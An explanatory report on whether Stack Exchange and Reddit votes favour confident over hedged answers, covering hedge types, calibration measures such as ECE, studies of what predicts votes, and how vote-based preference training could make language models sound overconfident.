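# Confident Tone, Hedged Answers and Forum Votes: Effects on Language Model Calibration

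## Forum votes, hedges and calibration: the basic ideas

Question-and-answer forums are websites where one person posts a question, others post answers, and readers vote on the posts. Stack Exchange is a network of such sites, each on its own subject. It grew out of Stack Overflow, a site for programmers that Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky created in 2008. Reddit, a general discussion site, has a similar voting system. The votes have accumulated into a large public record of which answers people liked, and developers of language models (the systems behind chatbots) can use that record to train their models to give answers people like. If voters prefer an answer that sounds certain to one that admits its limits, a model trained on their votes may come to sound surer than it should.

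### From a vote to a model's wording

Stack Exchange readers can vote an answer up or down. *ColdRoute* (2018), a study of how to match questions with experts, defines the vote score as the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. The sites rank answers by this score by default, according to *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025). The same paper reports that Stack Overflow alone has over 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

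The asker can also mark an answer as accepted, which puts a green check mark beside it and earns its writer 15 points of reputation. According to the site's explanation, reproduced in *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019), acceptance means only that the asker "received an answer that worked for him or her personally". Some askers never come back to accept an answer, and others don't move the mark when a better answer arrives. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) reports a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score and its acceptance, so neither can substitute for the other.

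A developer can turn votes into training data by taking two answers to the same question and labelling the one with the higher vote score as preferred, which makes a preference pair. The developer uses many such pairs to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a single score, until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The language model being trained, which researchers call the policy, then writes answers, and training shifts it towards those the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes this use of human preferences, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as a standard stage in building current models. Because the policy is trained on the reward model's scores and not directly on votes, a small habit among voters could influence it without anybody having chosen that result.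 No known study tests the whole process at once. Existing studies test separate steps, and some steps have much more evidence than others.

### Hedges, strengtheners and limits

A hedge is wording that signals the writer's uncertainty, such as "I think" or "probably"; some researchers call it a "weakener". A strengthener, such as "definitely" or "I'm sure", signals certainty. An answer with neither is a plain statement. Readers take plain statements as confident rather than neutral. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of chatbot answers to hard questions about capital cities, with the answers left out, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Nearly 90% relied on the plain statements, about the same share as for strengtheners, while about 90% chose to look up the answer after a hedge.

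Suppose a programmer asks whether the command `git reset --hard` deletes untracked files. Git is software that records versions of a folder, called commits. An untracked file is a file in the folder that Git keeps no record of. The command returns the folder to the state of a chosen commit. Three people reply. The first writes "No, it never does." The second writes "Usually not, except when an untracked file is in the way of a tracked one that Git needs to write." The third writes "I think not, but I'm not sure."

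The second reply is correct. According to Git's current documentation, the `--hard` option overwrites files with the version from the commit and "may overwrite untracked files". If the old commit contains notes.txt, and an unrelated, untracked notes.txt is now in the same place, the newer file is lost. The option also removes tracked files that the chosen commit lacks, including new files that the user has added with `git add` but never committed.

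Newren (2021), in *Documentation*, a patch to Git's manual, noted that some commands had "traditionally" removed untracked files that stood in the way, and proposed a line about this for the `--hard` entry, which had mentioned only changes to tracked files. A voter who checked the claim "it never does" against the old manual page would have found nothing to contradict it.

The second and third replies both stop short of a flat no, but for different reasons, and linguists have a vocabulary for the difference. Mamani Sanchez and Vogel (2013), in *IMHO*, a study of a software company's support forum, set out four classes of hedge that Ken Hyland had drawn from scientific articles:

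- Attribute hedges concern how well the description fits the world: "Prototypical mammals are land-dwellers" leaves room for whales.
- Reliability hedges concern how certain the writer is, as in a sentence that opens with "Probably".
- Reader-oriented hedges soften a claim that the writer does stand behind, so that the reader will accept it: "I think that if you reboot, the changes will take effect."
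- Writer-oriented hedges disclaim commitment: "Based on what you've said, you seem right."

An attribute hedge, such as "except when an untracked file is in the way", narrows a claim until it is true, while a reliability hedge, such as "I'm not sure", leaves the claim as broad as before. "I think" could be either a reliability hedge or a reader-oriented one, and the wording alone doesn't show which. Mamani Sanchez and Vogel expected readers of technical forums to prefer attribute hedges to reliability hedges, but their automatic tagging could not separate the two, and their main result (posts with no hedge earned the fewest "kudos") covers all kinds of hedges together.

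Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, make much the same distinction using older terms. Approximators such as "somewhat" or "about" change the content of a claim, while plausibility shields such as "I believe" lower the speaker's commitment to it. In Stack Exchange text, they found that "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 in questions, while "I'm sure" and "It must be" were more than twice as common in questions as in answers. Hedges do not always express doubt, however. In a sample they read by hand, 25 answers used "I think" to politely give an instruction or a correction ("I think this should work for you").

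When discussing calibration, it is clearer to use "hedge" only for expressions of the writer's own uncertainty, and to call "except when..." a limit on the claim. A definitive answer is one without qualification, whether or not it is right. A correctly qualified answer states limits that match where it is wrong, or doubts that match how often it is wrong. Definitive answers can be appropriate, as when someone asks whether `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes to tracked files and the reply is "Yes, always".

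The distinction also affects what vote counts can show. "No, it never does" and "I think not, but I'm not sure" give the same answer in different tones, so if the first gets more votes only for that reason, the difference is a tone effect. The reply with the exception makes a different claim, and it might gain votes because it is more informative or lose them because it is longer. A study that groups it with "I'm not sure" cannot separate the effect of tone on votes from the effect of content.

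### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the match between how sure a model is, or sounds, and how often it is right. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty of them are right. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every level p. The definition applies to collections of answers, so nobody can tell from a single reply about Git whether "90% sure" was the right thing to write.

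The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied to classifiers of images and documents before researchers took it up for language models. One sorts the answers into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. In the notation of *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), slightly shortened:

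$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers and |B_m| is the number in bin m. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each at 90% confidence, and seven are right. All ten fall in one bin, and ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2. Now add ten answers at 60% confidence, six of them right. The new bin has no gap between accuracy and confidence, and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE drops to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1, even though the gap at 90% confidence is unchanged. Ten answers are also too few to establish that a model is overconfident, since a perfectly calibrated one would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance.

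ECE uses absolute gaps, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A model can also have a low ECE without its confidence helping users tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. Many researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

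### Token probabilities, stated numbers and prose

"The model's confidence" can refer to three different things, and training may affect them differently. The first is token probability. A language model produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and assigns a probability to each. Averaging these probabilities over an answer gives a score that the reader never sees. The second is verbalized confidence, a level that the model states outright. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) gives the examples "61%" and "medium confidence". The third is hedging in ordinary prose, which is what forum voters react to.

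These measures can disagree about the same answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed across four sets of questions and found an average ECE of 0.433 for stated probabilities and 0.309 for token probabilities. But the token score depends on the text that comes before the answer. Changing only that text reversed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. So a finding that some kind of training "harms calibration" means little unless we know which signal the researchers measured and how they measured it.

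Prose is the hardest of the three to score, since "probably" is not a number. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the common remedies: people assign values to set phrases, researchers fit a mapping on a small sample, or a second language model reads the answer and estimates how sure it sounds. "I am not very sure" might then become 0.3. Such mappings are unreliable. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models rank words like "unlikely" much as people do but do not match people's calibration in using them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that a model does not use a given hedge consistently for the same level of its own confidence. They estimated that confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and checking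 how often its answers agreed. For GPT-5, the confidence associated with a hedge on one task predicted its confidence on that same task to within 0.11 on average, but the error grew to 0.26 on other tasks.

### When a hedge is worth having

How useful hedging is to a reader depends entirely on which answers are hedged. Suppose two people each answer 100 questions, get 70 right and hedge 30 answers. One hedges at random, so about 9 hedges fall on wrong answers and 21 on right ones, and a hedged answer is as likely to be wrong as any other. The other person puts 24 of the 30 hedges on wrong answers. A reader who double-checks only the hedged answers checks 30 in both cases, but catches about 9 errors in the first and 24 in the second.

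People do respond to well-placed hedges. In a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants played fifty rounds of the capital-city game, with feedback after each. Strengtheners always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, and the participants chose correctly 97% of the time. Another group saw hedges on five right answers during the first twenty rounds, and its accuracy in those rounds was 66%. A third group saw strengtheners on five wrong answers, and its accuracy was 76%. The groups were small and the game was artificial, but misplaced hedges and misplaced strengtheners both lowered accuracy.

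Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a single score that drops when a model hedges a claim it is confident in or fails to hedge one it is unsure of. They measured hedging against the model's own confidence, again estimated by repeated sampling, so a model that is sure of a falsehood and states it decisively would still score well. A model that always answers decisively gets 0.5. Without special instructions, the five GPT and Gemini models they tested never hedged. When asked to hedge if uncertain, the best model scored 0.70, but most stayed close to 0.5 because their hedges had little to do with their confidence.

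Newer evidence is mixed, largely because studies have prompted models differently. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 models on a hard multiple-choice test and found hedging in prose better calibrated than token probabilities or stated numbers, but its prompt asked the models to express uncertainty. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examined the hedges that five open-weight models used without being asked, on 142 factual questions, each posed once in full and once with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, though users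 who want a quick answer ask for much the same thing.

All these studies deal with doubt about the whole answer. Limiting the claim can help the person with the Git question more. "I think not, but I'm not sure" gives them a reason to check but no hint of what to check. They learn from the stated exception to look for an untracked file with the same name as one in the old commit, and to move it first. ECE doesn't measure this difference, because it is calculated from one confidence level and one right-or-wrong mark per answer. A grader whose answer key said only "no" would also mark "it never does" as correct.

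## How forum votes are cast and how far they track correctness

Stack Exchange users vote with one click and don't have to give a reason. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules at the time of the study. New users started with one point of reputation and needed 15 to vote an answer up and 125 to vote one down. Each upvote on an answer earned its writer 10 points, so a new user could upvote after receiving two upvotes on a single answer. That threshold keeps out brand-new accounts, but it doesn't test whether voters know the subject.

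### What a voter can see and check

Before reading an answer, a voter can see its position on the page, its length, its current score, whether the asker has accepted it, and its writer's reputation. Each cue may indicate something about quality. But answers are sorted by score by default, so position and score both reflect what earlier voters thought and are not separate evidence.

Reputation is a weak guide to expertise. IEEE Computer Society's *A Question (and an Answer) about Expertise in the Stack Overflow Universe* (2023) summarizes a study of more than 93,000 high-reputation users. About 12% of them owed their reputation to a single answer, and nearly 14% had earned more than half their points by asking questions.

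Voters can quickly test some claims, for example by running a suggested line of code to see whether it fixes an error. But a wrong claim can pass a quick test. In the `git reset --hard` example, a voter might create an untracked file, run the command and find the file still there. That result seems to confirm the false reply, "No, it never does", but it is equally consistent with the correctly qualified reply and with "I think not, but I'm not sure". The test gives the voter no new reason to prefer one of the three, so length, position and wording could still decide the vote.

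### Which cues predict votes

*The Myopia of Crowds* examined the voting records of 250 Stack Exchange communities from 2009 to September 2014, about 23 million votes in the 2016 version of the study. The researchers kept only questions with at least two answers, one of which the asker had accepted. They reconstructed 12 attributes of each answer as they stood just before each vote, including its place on the page, score, age, length and readability, and the writer's reputation. They used logistic regressions to estimate the probability that a given answer got the vote, and put the attributes on a common scale to compare their weights. They fitted separate models for each number of available answers from 2 to 20, and for votes before acceptance, votes after acceptance and the acceptances themselves.

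Page order and "word share", an answer's fraction of all the words in the answers to that question, had the largest weights. Reputation, links and readability mattered little. The plain word count had a slightly negative weight, so voters favoured answers that were long compared with the other answers to the same question, rather than long answers in general. Those answers may be more thorough, or they may just take up more of the screen. Page order and word share both had more weight for askers choosing an answer to accept than for voters.

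Voters tended to favour the answer the asker would later accept, but they usually favoured it more once it had the green check mark showing it was accepted. This difference grew with the number of answers. Since the mark doesn't improve the answer, it probably attracted some of the later votes itself.

The journal version of *The Myopia of Crowds* also tested how well its models, fitted on data through 2013, predicted choices in 2014. Predictions improved as answers accumulated, with an AUROC approaching or exceeding 0.9. For questions with many answers, a model that used only the answers' order on the page predicted about as well as the full model.

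There are two plausible reasons why voters lean on these cues more when there are more answers. Comparing ten answers is hard, so people may fall back on rules of thumb (heuristics). Or the people who vote late, when more answers are available, may be less careful voters. The records are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The researchers did find that the order in which answers arrived had little weight, which is evidence against a third explanation, that later answers attract votes because they are better. The weight of page order rises with the number of answers only if position is measured as a fraction of the list. With the raw position (first, second, third), it falls. The rise in the weight of word share does not seem to be an artefact of this kind.

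Timing looks much more important in a simpler analysis from *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (2026), which reports a correlation of −0.50 between an answer's delay and its usefulness score across 59,398 answers. But early answers have longer to be seen and to climb the page, and a raw correlation doesn't separate those advantages from quality.

The same difficulty arises in measuring the effect of page order. A good answer rises to the top and then gets more votes, partly because it is good and partly because it is at the top. The regressions include the existing score but no independent measure of quality, and the researchers say a laboratory study is needed. In *The impact of surface features on choice of (in)secure answers*, Van der Linden, Williams and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment on the related question of which answer a programmer chooses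 to use. According to *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025), they found that details displayed around an answer significantly affected the choice of both secure and insecure code.

### Politeness sways askers but not other voters

Wording could also act as a cue. Lee, Rui and Whinston (2019) studied one aspect, politeness, on Stack Exchange in *Is Best Answer Really the Best Answer?* Their data covered 770,414 answers to 422,980 questions, according to Texas McCombs' *Don’t Be Rude*, a summary from Whinston's university. They scored impoliteness by counting five kinds of marker: "why" or "how", negations such as "can't", sentences that start with "you", informal titles such as "dude", and the phrase "you can". This measure is crude because "You can't" may be the right answer.

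For every 10% increase in impoliteness, the asker was 8% less likely to choose the answer as best, though askers tolerated more rudeness from writers with a high reputation. The regression tables that Lee and colleagues published with the paper show no statistically significant link between impoliteness and other readers' votes across 154,937 answers (coefficient −0.24, standard error 0.32). In the same model, accepted answers received about twice as many votes as other answers with similar measured features, which is consistent with the green check mark attracting votes.

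Whinston attributes the result to other readers not taking a rude answer personally, since they did not ask the question. If so, the result may not extend to confidence, because a sure-sounding answer suggests to every reader, not only the person who asked, that the writer knows the subject.

The researchers also ran a randomized experiment, which supported the politeness bias. It used ten questions about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, with a polite and an impolite answer to each. At least four of the polite answers contain hedges, including one that opens "This might be wrong but I believe". Asked whether earnings are taxable, the polite writer says that the reader "may have to" treat them as income, while the impolite one starts with "Most definitely". In several pairs, then, people who preferred the polite answer were also preferring the hedged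 one, so the more certain wording does not always win. The hedges may have helped by softening the advice, or courtesy may have made up for the doubt they raised.

### Comparing vote scores with correctness

Voters' shortcuts would matter less if the answers they favoured were usually correct. Programming is a good field for checking this because researchers can judge code independently of votes.

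Fischer and colleagues studied security code in Java. They extracted 25,855 snippets from Stack Overflow answers and used software to find those that appeared more than once in similar form. They labelled 8,690 of these by hand, using fixed criteria such as whether the code relied on a broken encryption method. Of the 1,429 relevant answers, 644 (45%) contained insecure code.

Votes did not help readers tell secure answers from insecure ones. The insecure answers had a mean score of 14, against 5 for the secure ones, but a test that compares ranks instead of averages found no difference (p = 0.97), so a few very popular insecure answers probably explain the gap. Acceptance did not help either, since 45% of the accepted answers were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Users with at least 20,000 points of reputation did somewhat better, but 34% of their answers were still insecure.

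Answers about SSL and TLS, the protocols that encrypt a connection and check the server's identity, were insecure most often, at 70%. Typically, the asker's program can't connect because a security certificate fails the check, and a popular solution is to switch the check off. A voter who tries this sees the error disappear but is unlikely to see the harm, which occurs only if an attacker impersonates the server. In the largest group of near-identical insecure snippets, askers had accepted 13 of the 32 answers. Only one of the 32 included a caveat, which warned readers not to use the code in a finished product.

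Another easily missed defect is misuse of an application programming interface (API), the set of commands through which a program uses other software. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) compared 217,818 Stack Overflow posts with patterns of normal use derived from more than 380,000 Java projects. About 31% of the posts had potential violations that could make a program crash or waste resources, for example by leaving out a necessary check. Upvoted and accepted posts were not necessarily more reliable than others. An automatic comparison will flag some harmless code, but false alarms alone would not explain why votes did not track reliability.

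Votes track other measures of quality better than they track correctness. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (2026) cites a study in which Python snippets with fewer violations of coding rules tended to get more upvotes. *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025) concludes that the Stack Overflow community seems to pay more attention to higher-quality code. Votes also rise slightly with the writer's experience. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) estimates that 10% more experience with a skill brings 0.14% more votes.

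These results are compatible if voters reward the quality they can see. An experienced programmer can notice untidy code while reading it, but may miss a security hole even after the code passes a test. Votes may be a worse guide to correctness when a question has many answers. *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance* also found more errors in the code as questions gained more answers, which is when voters seem to rely most on position and relative length.

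Most of this evidence is several years old, and Stack Overflow has changed. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six security studies of the site with newer data, and four gave significantly different results. The two whose findings were replicated concerned the misuse of cryptography in Java. Fischer and colleagues examined the same area, but the six studies did not include their comparison of votes.

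### Why a confident answer might look like a better one

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, proposed that people who cannot check advice can still judge the adviser by a "confidence heuristic", taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. Their participants compared fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that stocks would rise, and tended to prefer an adviser whose probabilities were too extreme to one who was less confident and better calibrated. The heuristic is reasonable when advisers know how much they know, since the more confident one will then usually be better informed, but it fails when some advisers are overconfident.

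Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished the adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events. They rated advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

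The two findings are compatible, because people may welcome a probability in place of a flat prediction and still assume that an adviser who says 95% knows more than one who says 70%. On a forum, "I think not, but I'm not sure" casts doubt on the writer's knowledge, whereas "Usually not, except when an untracked file is in the way" describes uncertainty in the situation and sounds well informed. If voters behave like these participants, they should penalize the first reply more than the second.

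Forum voters may, however, be less forgiving of uncertainty than people judging a forecaster. Nobody can know for certain how a future event will turn out, so a forecaster who gives a probability is not admitting ignorance. But what a Git command does can be known, so a writer who is "70% sure" about it reveals that somebody else could know better.

### What happens when errors come to light

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, found that people gave confident but inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings when they could see how accurate the advisers had been. When that information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in paying to see a more confident adviser's record, so confidence can delay the discovery of an adviser's errors.

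Forum readers often learn about errors from comments under an answer. For *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for comments containing words such as "outdated" or "deprecated" and found 52,177 answers that other users had apparently flagged as obsolete. They checked a sample by hand and confirmed about three quarters of it. In 58.4% of cases the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so the advice was probably already out of date when it was posted.

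Early warnings that an answer was obsolete did not usually lead users to update it. In a sample of 669 answers that the researchers had confirmed were obsolete, users updated only 20.5%. Askers had accepted 44.1% of all flagged answers, and the researchers found no asker who later switched their acceptance to another answer.

Many readers would not have seen the warnings either. Stack Overflow showed at most five comments under an answer until the reader clicked for more. It put the highest-scoring comments first and, when scores were equal, the older ones. Since 87% of comments had a score of zero, the site usually showed the oldest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?*, studied answers with hidden comments. On those answers, 42.5% of the comments that mentioned obsolescence were hidden, as were 36.7% of those containing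 the word "error". Answers with hidden comments made up only 5.8% of the total, but their pages drew about 30% of all views.

Later readers who see a correction can vote the answer down, but the earlier upvotes stay unless the voters come back and change them. An answer's score therefore combines the judgments of people who had different information. A wrong answer's high score may come mostly from votes cast before anyone pointed out the mistake.

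### When tone can sway a vote

Wording can influence a vote most when the claim is hard to check. If a voter can see right away whether a one-line fix works, a confident tone has little effect on the vote. It could have more effect when several answers pass a quick test, as with the Git command, or when the damage appears much later, as with a disabled certificate check.

Votes also depend on what the voter knows. Someone who knows Git well will recognize "No, it never does" as wrong, however firmly the writer puts it, and can see that the reply with the exception is better informed. A voter without that knowledge has to guess which writer knows more, and may take a flat "never" as a sign of expertise. Even a voter with a high reputation can make this mistake, because people can earn their points in one subject and vote in another.

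Whether the mistake hurts the writer's score depends on when someone points it out. Suppose ten people upvote "No, it never does" in its first week, and a month later somebody who has lost a file explains the exception in a comment. The ten votes still count, and they help keep the answer near the top, where the next voter will see it first. If the comment had come within minutes, the same confident wording could have counted against the writer.

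## Whether forum voters favour definitive answers

Three studies have measured how votes vary with the certainty of a post, with mixed results. On a software company's support forum, posts with hedges got slightly more approval than posts without. On Reddit, tentative submissions did slightly worse than others, and definitive answers beat less definitive ones by a modest margin. All three studies compared posts by different people, so the posts differed in content as well as tone.

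### Counting hedge words

Mamani Sanchez and Vogel measured certainty by searching 172,253 posts on the support forum for words and phrases that signal doubt. They searched for 76 first-person phrases, such as "I think" and "IMHO" (in my humble opinion), and 109 other hedges, such as "seem", "unclear" and "sometimes". About 62% of the posts contained at least one of these. Users of the forum could give "kudos" to a post they found useful or relevant.

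The researchers grouped the posts by the kinds of hedge they contained, in four slightly different ways, and compared mean kudos. Posts without hedges earned the least. Posts that hedged only with first-person phrases also did poorly, while posts with both kinds of hedge did better. But the group means differed little, ranging from roughly 1.4 to 1.6 kudos.

This result could arise even if voters didn't like hedges. A long post has more chances to contain a listed word and more room for useful help. In one of the four groupings, the researchers divided the hedge counts by the post's length, but a post with no hedges has a count of zero at any length, so a short "Thanks, that worked" would still go into the group without hedges. The writer's standing may also explain the result. Users with a rank on the forum, which depended partly on kudos, were among those who used first-person hedges most,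 and readers may have valued their posts for other reasons.

The averages also cover only posts that had received at least one kudo, so they can't show whether a hedge raises or lowers a post's chance of getting any. The lists also mix different kinds of phrases. "Sometimes" can limit a claim without expressing doubt about it, and the first-person list started from a set of phrases that includes "I know".

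Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) dealt with the writer's standing much more carefully in *The Language of Approval*. They started with 11 million submissions to 100 Reddit communities between May and September 2020. They counted a score as high if it was in the top quarter for that community and month, and compared high-scoring submissions with ones from the bottom half posted in the same community on the same day. This left them with about 813,000 submissions.

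For the first two weeks of May, the researchers recorded how often each user posted, what scores the posts usually got and how many posts moderators removed. From this they estimated each later submission's chance of a high score, ignoring its wording, and then compared submissions with similar chances within the same community. They also adjusted for the day and the hour. They measured wording with LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. Its "tentative" category includes "maybe" and "perhaps".

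An increase of one standard deviation in tentative words multiplied the odds of a high score by 0.97. In a sample with three low-scoring submissions for every high-scoring one, that would lower a typical submission's chance of a high score from 25% to 24.4%. The odds ratio was 0.98 for awards, which users paid for, and the effect on "gold", a rarer paid reward, was not significant. Other features mattered far more, including the share of sentences that were questions (odds ratio 0.71) and readability (1.40).

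LIWC also counts words that express certainty, but these are not among the significant predictors of a high score. The submissions therefore provide evidence of a small penalty for hedging, but not of a bonus for expressing certainty. The size of the penalty did not differ detectably between new and older accounts.

Goyal and colleagues call their estimates causal, on the assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both the wording and the score. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption, and there is reason to doubt it. Someone with little to report may write "maybe" more often, and readers may be voting on the thin content rather than the wording. A submission also opens a discussion, so it may be a story, a picture or a request for help, and doubt in a request for help has nothing to do with whether an answer is right.

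### Comparing answers to the same question

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of Reddit comments replying to the same post, which are much closer to the data developers use in training. They kept pairs in which the preferred comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other, and took no more than 1,000 pairs from any one community.

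Instead of starting with a list of words, they used software to find the ways in which the two answers in a pair tend to differ. The method has four steps:

1. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's, which leaves a numerical record of how the two differ.
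2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each of these differences from a short menu of features. The menu has 32 features, and the network uses about four of them per pair. This restriction pushes each feature towards one recurring contrast, such as formal against informal. A positive value means that the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value that the second does.
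3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values for a feature and describes the contrast in words. It makes five attempts, each with different examples. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the feature's actual values. They discard the feature if even the best match is not statistically significant. For Reddit, 25 of the 32 features survived.
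4. A logistic regression estimates how well each feature predicts which answer voters preferred.

The regression for feature j is

$$\Pr(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

z_j is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The coefficient β_j measures how strongly the feature predicts the vote for a given difference in length. To express this as a win rate, the researchers refit the model with z_j set to 1 if the first answer has more of the feature and 0 if the second does. They leave out pairs without the feature and calculate the average change in the predicted win rate.

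For the feature described as "gives a definitive, unqualified answer", the change was 8 percentage points. Since the researchers had randomly swapped the order of the answers, this means that the more definitive answer won about 54% of the time and the less definitive one about 46%. The feature was present in 12% of pairs. Several of the other Reddit features in the appendix also concern certainty, caution or directness:

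| What one answer does more than the other | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 | 19% |
| Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| Answers directly, with substantive and relevant information | +8 | 18% |
| Answers without deferring or disputing the question's premise | +1 | 19% |
| Gives cautionary and corrective advice | 0 | 11% |
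| Suggests cautious alternatives instead of specific products or bold action | −4 | 10% |

Reddit voters seem to care much more about getting direct advice than about certainty itself. They did not mark down warnings or corrections, and they marked down cautious suggestions only slightly, if at all. Only 12 of the 25 features predicted votes significantly after correction for multiple tests, so the smallest effects in the table may be noise. Giving reasons made little difference. Recommendations with context gained 4 points, and those without justification gained 3.

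The feature descriptions are only approximate. Two of the Reddit features have nearly the same description, a long or detailed answer with explanations, yet one raises the win rate by 29 points and the other lowers it by 10. The descriptions must omit some difference between them, and the same could be true of "definitive". The less definitive answer in a pair might say "I'm not sure", but it might also say "it depends on your budget" or fail to answer the question. The 8-point effect may therefore combine a preference for a confident tone with a preference for answers that take a position. The features also leave out much of what voters respond to. Together they predicted Reddit votes with an AUC of 0.717, compared with 0.833 for a reward model trained on the preference pairs.

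Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics or coding, but kept doubtful cases. They reasoned that correctness might decide the votes on such questions and that embeddings probably don't capture it. One line in their appendix describes the filter the other way round, apparently by mistake. The result therefore concerns questions on which reasonable people can disagree. It doesn't show that voters prefer wrong answers, or that they prefer definitive answers to a question like the one about `git reset --hard`.

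The researchers also warn that the features they studied may not cause people's votes. The regression adjusts for answer length but not for author or position on the page. The cause matters less for training, though, because a reward model can learn from anything that predicts the vote.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement probably comes partly from people voting on answers to different kinds of questions. On a support forum, a helper often has to diagnose a fault from a few lines of description, so "it seems to be the driver" may be the strongest claim they can responsibly make. The asker can then test the suggestion. On Reddit, someone asking which laptop to buy may want someone else to choose, which an answer of "it depends" doesn't do.

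Movva and colleagues found similar variation when they applied their method to people's ratings of chatbot answers. PRISM is a collection of conversations in which the organizers encouraged people to raise contentious topics. Its participants disliked both answers that asserted definitive opinions, which lost 8 points, and answers that expressed uncertainty instead of answering, which lost 10. On LMArena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, cautious and noncommittal answers lost 21 points. People's preference for certainty therefore varies with the setting.

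Counting hedging words also gives "maybe" the same weight whether it qualifies the main claim or a side remark, but an answer with one "perhaps" in its last line can still be definitive about everything the asker wanted to know. Movva and colleagues compared whole answers, which is closer to how voters read them but makes it harder to tell which words produced the effect.

Length could explain why hedges appeared to help on the support forum. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much adjusting for factors like length can matter. The researchers analysed 2.16 million tweets about scientific findings from about 888,000 users, and used a language model trained on human ratings to score each tweet's uncertainty from 1 to 7. In a check on 100 tweets, the scores correlated only moderately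 (0.42) with readers' impressions.

Uncertain tweets tended to be longer, and longer tweets got more retweets. When the researchers compared tweets by the same user without further adjustment, an increase of one standard deviation in uncertainty was associated with 2% fewer retweets. After they adjusted for length, number of followers, emotional language and other features, the penalty was about 4%. Length had by far the largest effect of the text features they adjusted for. If hedged posts on the support forum were also longer, their length could have hidden or even reversed a similar penalty there.

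Users whose tweets were on average one standard deviation more uncertain also got about 10% fewer retweets. This larger gap may reflect differences between people as well as between styles, so the comparison within each user is more informative. Even that comparison does not show whether the uncertain tweets described less interesting findings.

### The same message in two tones

To test the wording itself, Stavrova and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite ten of the tweets, each in a certain and an uncertain version. In one pair, a study of a probiotic either "unequivocally demonstrates" that it helps the body absorb amino acids or "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. Each of 292 participants read five certain and five uncertain messages, and never saw both versions of the same tweet.

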